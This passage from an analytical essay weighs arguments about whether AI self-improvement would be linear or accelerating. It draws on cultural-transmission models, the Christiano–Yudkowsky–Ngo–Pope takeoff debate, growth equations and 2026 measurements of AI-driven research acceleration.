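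Stone tools are also only part of the record. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, judged how much teaching people would have needed to pass on 103 Palaeolithic practices. They conclude that people could explain things to each other by 600,000 years ago at the latest, and that the crucial period for modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. They caution that some present-day African foragers leave few lasting traces of their symbolic culture, so the absence of artefacts does not prove that people lacked the ability. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record of the earliest tools long enough to infer that people lost the knowledge of how to make them. Toolmakers may therefore have kept a tradition going for a very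 long time while adding little to it. But these tools were simple enough to reinvent, so a continuous record does not prove that each generation learned to make them from the last.

### Copying fidelity

A small improvement in learning from others can have a large effect. Suppose one person invents a skill, each holder tries to teach it to one pupil, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chain always includes the inventor, includes a second person with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. Its expected length is

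1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

If each pupil has a 90% chance of learning the skill, the expected chain is 10 people long. At 95% it is 20, so a gain of five percentage points doubles the time available for someone to improve the skill or combine it with another. Going from 50% to 55% lengthens the chain only from 2 to about 2.2. With more pupils per teacher, there is a threshold for the skill's survival. If each holder teaches two people, and each learns the skill with probability *p*, the expected number of holders changes by a factor of 2*p* per generation, so the skill tends to die out when *p* is below a half and to spread when it is above.

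Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, tested this idea in a simulation. A group starts with two cultural traits out of ten possible basic inventions. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another basic trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. The rate of loss, which represents copying errors, explained 75% of the variation in how cumulative a culture became. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of new invention had no significant effect. Cumulative culture appeared only when losses made up at most half of all events, and it increased sharply when their share fell from 50% to 40%.

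Some of that threshold is built into the model. Every event either adds a trait or removes one, so a group's stock can keep growing only if losses are less than half of events. With losses at 40%, 5,000 events would bring 3,000 gains and 2,000 losses, leaving about 1,000 traits, while at 60% the group would repeatedly lose all its traits. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. However, they had no measurements of copying fidelity in real species, so the model shows only that a small difference in fidelity could have been enough.

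These results partly support Chollet, because a lineage could go from a few crude traditions to an ever-growing technology without its members becoming much better at solving problems alone. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes laboratory experiments in which successive groups of participants improved a design by copying whatever had succeeded, without an accurate idea of why it worked. The results also partly support Yudkowsky, because if the improvement in copying came from brains, a modest change in brains had enormous consequences. But those consequences would then be enormous mostly because of where the change fell on the curve, so we could infer little from their size about the return on general thinking ability.

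The formula also bears on whether we are barely over the threshold. Chains grow fastest as copying approaches perfection, from 10 people at 90% to 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. This is the opposite of the case in which the first 1% brings most of the benefit. Copying also improved more than once. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists evolved improvements such as language, followed by cultural ones such as teaching and, after the Industrial Revolution, compulsory schooling. But longer chains are valuable only while lost knowledge is what holds a culture back. Libraries and computers already preserve proofs and programs almost perfectly, so AIs would gain more from absorbing that kind of knowledge quickly than from losing less of it.

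### Whether selection changed direction

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a different explanation of the human leap in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* ("takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it). He argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at a chimpanzee's life, which overlaps only partly with being good at technology, science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at culture without giving them an advantage that selection would favour. Once such abilities began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, selection could improve them quickly.

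Christiano adds that selection cannot look ahead and acts mainly on individuals. Knowledge is extremely valuable to a group, but someone who passes it on may gain almost nothing. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to improve without a comparable jump. If he is right, the rapid growth of human technology does not show how much a given amount of selection for intelligence produces, because much of the earlier selection was for something else.

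Models of social learning give this some support. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a population that already relied on social learning could develop cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85%, while a population that started with mostly solitary learners needed nearly perfect copying. A "fitness valley" separates the two, in which a little social learning leaves an animal worse off than none. Selection tends to keep a species out of such a valley even if fitness is higher on the other side, but an engineer who knew what was there could cross it on purpose. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) likewise suggests that accurate copying evolves only under strict conditions, which could explain why many animals have culture but hardly any build on it.

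Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied in 2020 in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that developers may not know which changes to pursue. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Christiano's argument needs two claims to be true. Ngo gives a 50% probability to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and 30% to the second, that developers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful change to their systems.

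Ngo also gives very rough probabilities for three explanations of why chimpanzees lack advanced culture. He gives 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour it. He finds this hard to reconcile with altruism in chimpanzees and other animals, which also had to evolve even though it disadvantages individuals. He gives 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use to animals without strong general and social skills, because they make too many copying errors. In that case, usefulness would rise abruptly even if someone had been selecting for usefulness all along, and the same could happen with AI. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex for such animals to acquire.

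Two features of machine learning could make an oversight more serious. If a new idea multiplies the value of computing power, finding it late, when computers are far more powerful, produces a bigger jump than finding it early. Developers also shape a neural network's abilities indirectly, by choosing a training task and hoping that the skills it rewards carry over to what they want, so they could repeat evolution's mistake while trying to build something useful. A commenter under *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that Christiano's point concerns what the process rewards, not whether humans are better optimisers than evolution. That is a fair reading of Christiano, but if developers reward only what they can measure, their target may also differ from usefulness.

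Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in a 2021 online discussion. He agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are selecting for general ability, but he thought the human case was still evidence about how minds can work. Our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain can design nuclear plants. He concluded that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can bring ability in many fields at once, whatever selection was favouring. He complained that Christiano had only given reasons why the human growth curve might not apply, without deriving a different one from the evidence.

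Yudkowsky is right that a change of target does not explain away the existence of such a design. It does affect how capable a system already is when developers find the design, and therefore how large the jump is. Christiano expects them to find it early, in systems much weaker than humans. Yudkowsky called this very plausible, but replied that a project could then give the system a hundred times more computing power, and that the system might already have abilities no early hominid had, such as writing code. They disagree less about chimpanzees than about what happens soon after an AI first becomes general.

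### Learning that died with each generation

Quintin Pope, also an alignment researcher, argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect one often compare AI training to evolution, a slow process that produced a much faster one, human learning.

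Pope replies that animals were always learning fast, but nearly everything they learned died with them. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it retains about 120,000 updates per generation, so Pope estimates that it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, humans took off because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, because it updates the network directly instead of running a learner through billions of steps and then deleting it.

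The figure is crude because it equates one brain update with one generation of natural selection. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Lewis and Laland mention 39 traditions that are common in some chimpanzee populations and absent from others. If passing on some learning were enough, chimpanzees should have advanced rapidly too. Pope's explanation therefore needs something like the copying threshold, above which knowledge accumulates faster than it disappears.

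With that addition, it is a good reason not to expect the same leap again. Language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start, so their developers have not left culture unused, as natural selection did. But other kinds of waste are possible. If a model solves a problem for one user and the solution is lost to every other copy, a reliable way to keep and share such solutions could bring another jump. Christiano and Ngo disagree about whether developers would find it early and improve it gradually.

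### Abrupt or merely fast

None of these objections supports Chollet's claim that progress is linear. Christiano expects hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. When he writes in the same essay that progress in usefulness is "much more likely to be linear", he is contrasting it with a sudden jump. His test for a continuous takeoff, which *What role should evolutionary analogies play* also uses, is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI could arrive before the economy shows any such acceleration.

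Ngo points out that even Christiano's version is much faster than any mainstream view. He would class both men's positions as fast takeoff and compare them with the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI will only move the world to a steeper exponential. Pope rejects the evolutionary analogy but still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AIs contribute to AI research or seek out better training data. Chollet can cite their doubts about how much the human leap tells us about AI, but his conclusion that progress will be linear contradicts what most of them expect.

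## Whether self-improvement would be linear or accelerating

Natural selection improved hominid brains from outside, whereas in Good's loop the improved mind does the next round of improving. Yudkowsky connects the two by "folding in" the evolutionary curve, which means assuming that better minds are as hard to find as they were for natural selection, but replacing the steady pressure of selection with the mind's own current ability. He reasons that if steady pressure was enough to produce humans, pressure that grows with every success should produce much faster growth.

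### Folding in the curve

A simple model, which is not Yudkowsky's own, makes the step easier to examine. Let *P* be the total optimisation so far, meaning all the work that selection or a designer has put into improving a mind, and let *I* be the mind's ability. Suppose *I* = *P*^*a*. If *a* is 1, doubling the total work doubles ability. If *a* is 1/2, doubling ability takes four times the work. Under steady outside pressure, *P* grows by the same amount in every unit of time. In a self-improving mind, *P* grows at the rate *I*, because the mind does the work itself. Its ability then changes at the rate

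d*I*/d*t* = *a* · *P*^(*a* − 1) · *I* = *a* · *I*^(2 − 1/*a*).

Starting from an ability of 1, the two processes give these results after ten units of time:

| *a* | Steady outside work | Self-improvement | How self-improvement proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | slows down |
| 1/2 | 3.3 | 6 | linear in time |
| 2/3 | 4.9 | 19 | accelerates, but less than exponentially |
| 1 | 11 | about 22,000 | exponential |
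| 2 | 121 | none, as growth has no limit | becomes infinite after 1 unit |

The second row shows Chollet's linear progress. Progress is linear or slower only if ability rises no faster than the square root of the work that goes into it. Diminishing returns on optimisation are not enough, because the third row has them too and growth still accelerates there.

The exponent determines the shape of growth but not its pace. Suppose the mind adds optimisation at a rate of *cI* instead of *I*. If *a* is 1, ability doubles every 0.69/*c* units of time, so if *c* is 0.001 per year, doubling takes almost 700 years. That growth is exponential but too slow to call an explosion. With a large enough *c*, a mind that improves linearly could surpass humans within a month.

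Yudkowsky expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough" when a mind improves itself without outside help. A mind too weak to add much to what millions of years of selection achieved will stall, while a stronger one will improve faster and faster. Perhaps only a narrow range of minds in between would improve slowly and steadily. Today's AI systems work alongside human researchers, so a long period of moderate gains from that partnership would not refute him.

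### Estimating the exponent from fossils

Yudkowsky thinks natural selection produced a "linear or moderately superlinear" curve of intelligence against cumulative optimisation, which means an *a* of 1 or somewhat more. But fossils at best show ability against time. If ability grew as *t*^*m* and cumulative selection as *t*^*n*, then *a* is *m*/*n*. Linear growth in ability under constant selection gives an *a* of 1, which makes growth exponential once ability feeds back into optimisation. If selection on brains instead intensified in proportion to elapsed time, cumulative selection grew as *t*², and the same linear growth in ability gives an *a* of 1/2. Growth with feedback would then be linear, as Chollet argues.

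Yudkowsky accepts that selection intensified, but *a* could still be 1 if ability accelerated too, for example if ability and cumulative selection both grew as *t*². The two accelerations would have to roughly match, though, and nobody has measured how much selection on intelligence there was.

The value of *a* also depends on the units of *I*. In the model, *I* must be the amount of optimisation a mind can supply per unit of time, which skull volumes and stone tools don't measure. Suppose brain volume grew as the square root of cumulative selection, but the ability to design better minds grows as the square of brain volume. Then *a* is 1/2 if *I* is measured by brain volume, but 1 if it is measured by design ability.

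The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the same difficulty in measurements of AI. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord sees no obvious reason to prefer either measure. A claim that intelligence grows linearly is therefore incomplete without a specified scale, and Chollet's essay relies on several informal ones.

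### Engineers and natural selection

The exponent for engineers may also differ from the exponent for evolution. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find improvements more easily because they can imagine a finished design and work backwards. Natural selection mostly builds through intermediate forms that are themselves useful, so it has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, for example inside the enzyme ATP synthase. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind at any given level should be easier for engineers to build than it was for selection, although selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

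Even if every step toward human intelligence is easier for engineers than it was for natural selection, the later steps could still be harder for engineers than the earlier ones. Suppose selection needed 100 units of work to reach *Homo erectus* and another 10 to reach us, while engineers need 1 unit and then 9. The second step takes engineers nine times as much work as the first, whereas it took selection a tenth as much. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished by a case of this kind, in which engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* would already have built most of a human.

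This is a good argument about someone who builds a hominid brain, but AI developers have not built one. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that if the 80 and 90 years did happen, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, and that their method did not extend to what humans can do. Developers of language models have taken a route that no animal took, training on human writing from the start. This route may be easier than evolution's at the end as well as at the beginning, but the order in which hominids acquired their abilities is a poor guide to which parts of it are hard.

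### World output and the pace of science

Chollet draws his evidence that self-improvement is linear from civilisation rather than fossils. He writes that no complex real-world system follows *X*(*t* + 1) = *X*(*t*) · *a* with *a* above 1, the equation for exponential growth. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that world GDP obviously refutes this. He adds that every input the economy needs must have kept up or been replaced, or growth would have stopped. He says a smart agent would get around bottlenecks as economies do.

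GDP refutes the general statement, but it is a poor measure of problem-solving ability because it also grows with the number of people and machines. Productivity growth is closer to what Chollet means. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper mentions an estimate that total-factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, grew by about 0.75% a year in developed countries for much of the twentieth century and by 0.25% after the mid-1970s. It doubles in 93 years at the first rate and in 278 at the second. Yudkowsky points out that this growth is still exponential, but over a few decades it would be hard to tell from a straight line.

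Chollet's own evidence comes from science. He thinks that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics was not moving much faster in 2017 than in 1920, and that medicine had improved linearly for decades. These are judgements about how important discoveries were, but Yudkowsky broadly agrees with them about recent history. He blames the lack of acceleration on human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", a problem he doesn't expect a single unified agent to have. He also notes that every new scientist has to start learning from scratch.

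A rival to his explanation is that ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. If research effort grew exponentially while achievements grew linearly, achievements rose only with the logarithm of effort. That is a lower return than in any row of the table, and a mind facing it would improve more and more slowly, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". Better institutions would help at first, but achievements would still rise only with the logarithm of effort.

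Economists have a standard way to separate these effects, which Ord explains. In a model that Jones published in 1995, technology *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*),

where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* their productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. A larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. With a fixed number of researchers, technology cannot grow even exponentially, and Jones attributes its exponential growth to a growing population.

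AI changes this because better technology can supply more researchers. If *A* is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, then a fixed stock of computers provides research labour proportional to *A*, which raises the exponent on *A* to 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is faster than exponential if *λ* exceeds *β*, and linear only if *β* equals 1 + *λ*.

The historical record could in principle distinguish these cases. Steady growth in the model requires *β*/*λ* to equal the growth rate of researchers divided by the growth rate of technology. If *λ* is 0.5 and the number of researchers grew by 2% a year while technology grew by 1%, *β* would be 1 and the new exponent 0.5, so AI-driven progress would accelerate. If the number of researchers had grown by 4% a year for the same 1% growth in technology, *β* would be 2 and the exponent −0.5, so progress would slow down. Chollet is right that falling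 returns on research matter, but the conclusion depends on how steeply they fall in AI research, which may differ from physics or medicine. Ord also cautions that the model describes growing efficiency, not intelligence, so it may understate what is possible.

Over longer periods, linear growth fits badly. Ord cites Kremer's finding that population and the economy grew faster and faster over the last million years, with the growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people alive. More people produced more ideas, which supported more people. This feedback loop accelerated, and it is the kind Chollet describes, in which civilisation, rather than any one brain, improves itself.

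Yudkowsky puts less weight on such history than his remark about GDP suggests. He finds it plausible that if human brains stayed the same and had no help from AI, technology would change about as much between 2000 and 2100 as it did between 1900 and 2000. He argues that self-improvement would accelerate because an AI could use its inventions to give itself a larger or faster brain, which the people who invented agriculture, science and computers could not do.

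Chollet denies that this makes much difference, because he thinks brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for ordinary computers to run their experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which allows for a large bottleneck but would still be a large speedup.

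### How long each round takes

The infinite growth in the last row of the table depends on improvements feeding back instantly, but real developers have to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

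If each round takes at least a fixed time, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow very fast. With *a* at 2 and one round per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 4, 36, 1,764 and about 3.3 million.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, since rewriting the software around a model takes seconds but developing a better training process takes months and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. Once rounds reach that minimum, growth is linear in time, as Chollet says, if each round adds the same amount, but exponential if each adds the same percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible. He sketches a path on which progress starts at a human pace, accelerates as AI takes over the research and shortens each round, continues as a much faster exponential, and finally levels off.

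Over a long enough period, that path looks like an S-curve, which Chollet allows for, so he and Ord could agree on the overall shape. Good's idea depends on how far above human ability the curve flattens and how quickly it gets there. Ord notes that even if the shape stayed the same, AI that sped up research tenfold would compress a decade of progress into a year.

### Measurements of AI research

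In 2017 the argument had to rely on analogies, but AI now does enough AI research to measure its effect. The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

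METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Most of the evidence concerns well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

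Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour a doubling of progress implies. Capabilities depend on algorithms and training compute, so if compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as they used to. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates the increase at about tenfold by now, while Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

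We can use these numbers to estimate the size of Chollet's bottlenecks. If each tenfold increase in labour doubles the pace of progress, a thousand times the labour would make progress only eight times faster, much less than the fiftyfold increase that Yudkowsky guessed. But AI's contribution to research labour grows as AI improves, so Cotra does not conclude that progress will level off. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Growth can accelerate despite strongly diminishing returns, as in the third row of the table.

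Whether AI's contribution keeps growing depends on the work it still does badly. A calculation in a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, on the forum LessWrong assumes that half of a researcher's time goes into work other than coding and that AI speeds up only the coding. A tenfold speed-up then raises output by a factor of 1.8, and an infinite one by a factor of 2. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how uneven its agents' skills are. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI had already warned in September that bottlenecks would probably make overall progress lag behind its measures of agent use.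 People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

A doubled pace counts against Chollet's prediction that better brains "will not qualitatively affect" civilisation's loop, if one counts a doubling within about a year as a qualitative change. It is weaker evidence about whether growth is linear or accelerating, because growth can speed up once and then stay linear. The research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and found that three had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines fitted those three best, with the steeper line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several curves that keep accelerating also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. One of the three measures is the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete, so a straight line on that measure means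 exponential growth in task length.

Public data may also lag behind actual progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single jump with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, but that this reading fails when the unreleased models METR saw are included. However, Chollet later defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. By that definition, even a steep rise in benchmark scores need not mean that intelligence has grown, since developers might have achieved it with more data and computing power.

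Ord argues that a short run of measurements can't settle the question, because returns that look explosive can later fall off and weak returns can recover. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential but not on course to become infinite. He would treat rising returns as limited evidence for an explosion and falling returns as limited evidence against one, and he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long each round of training takes.
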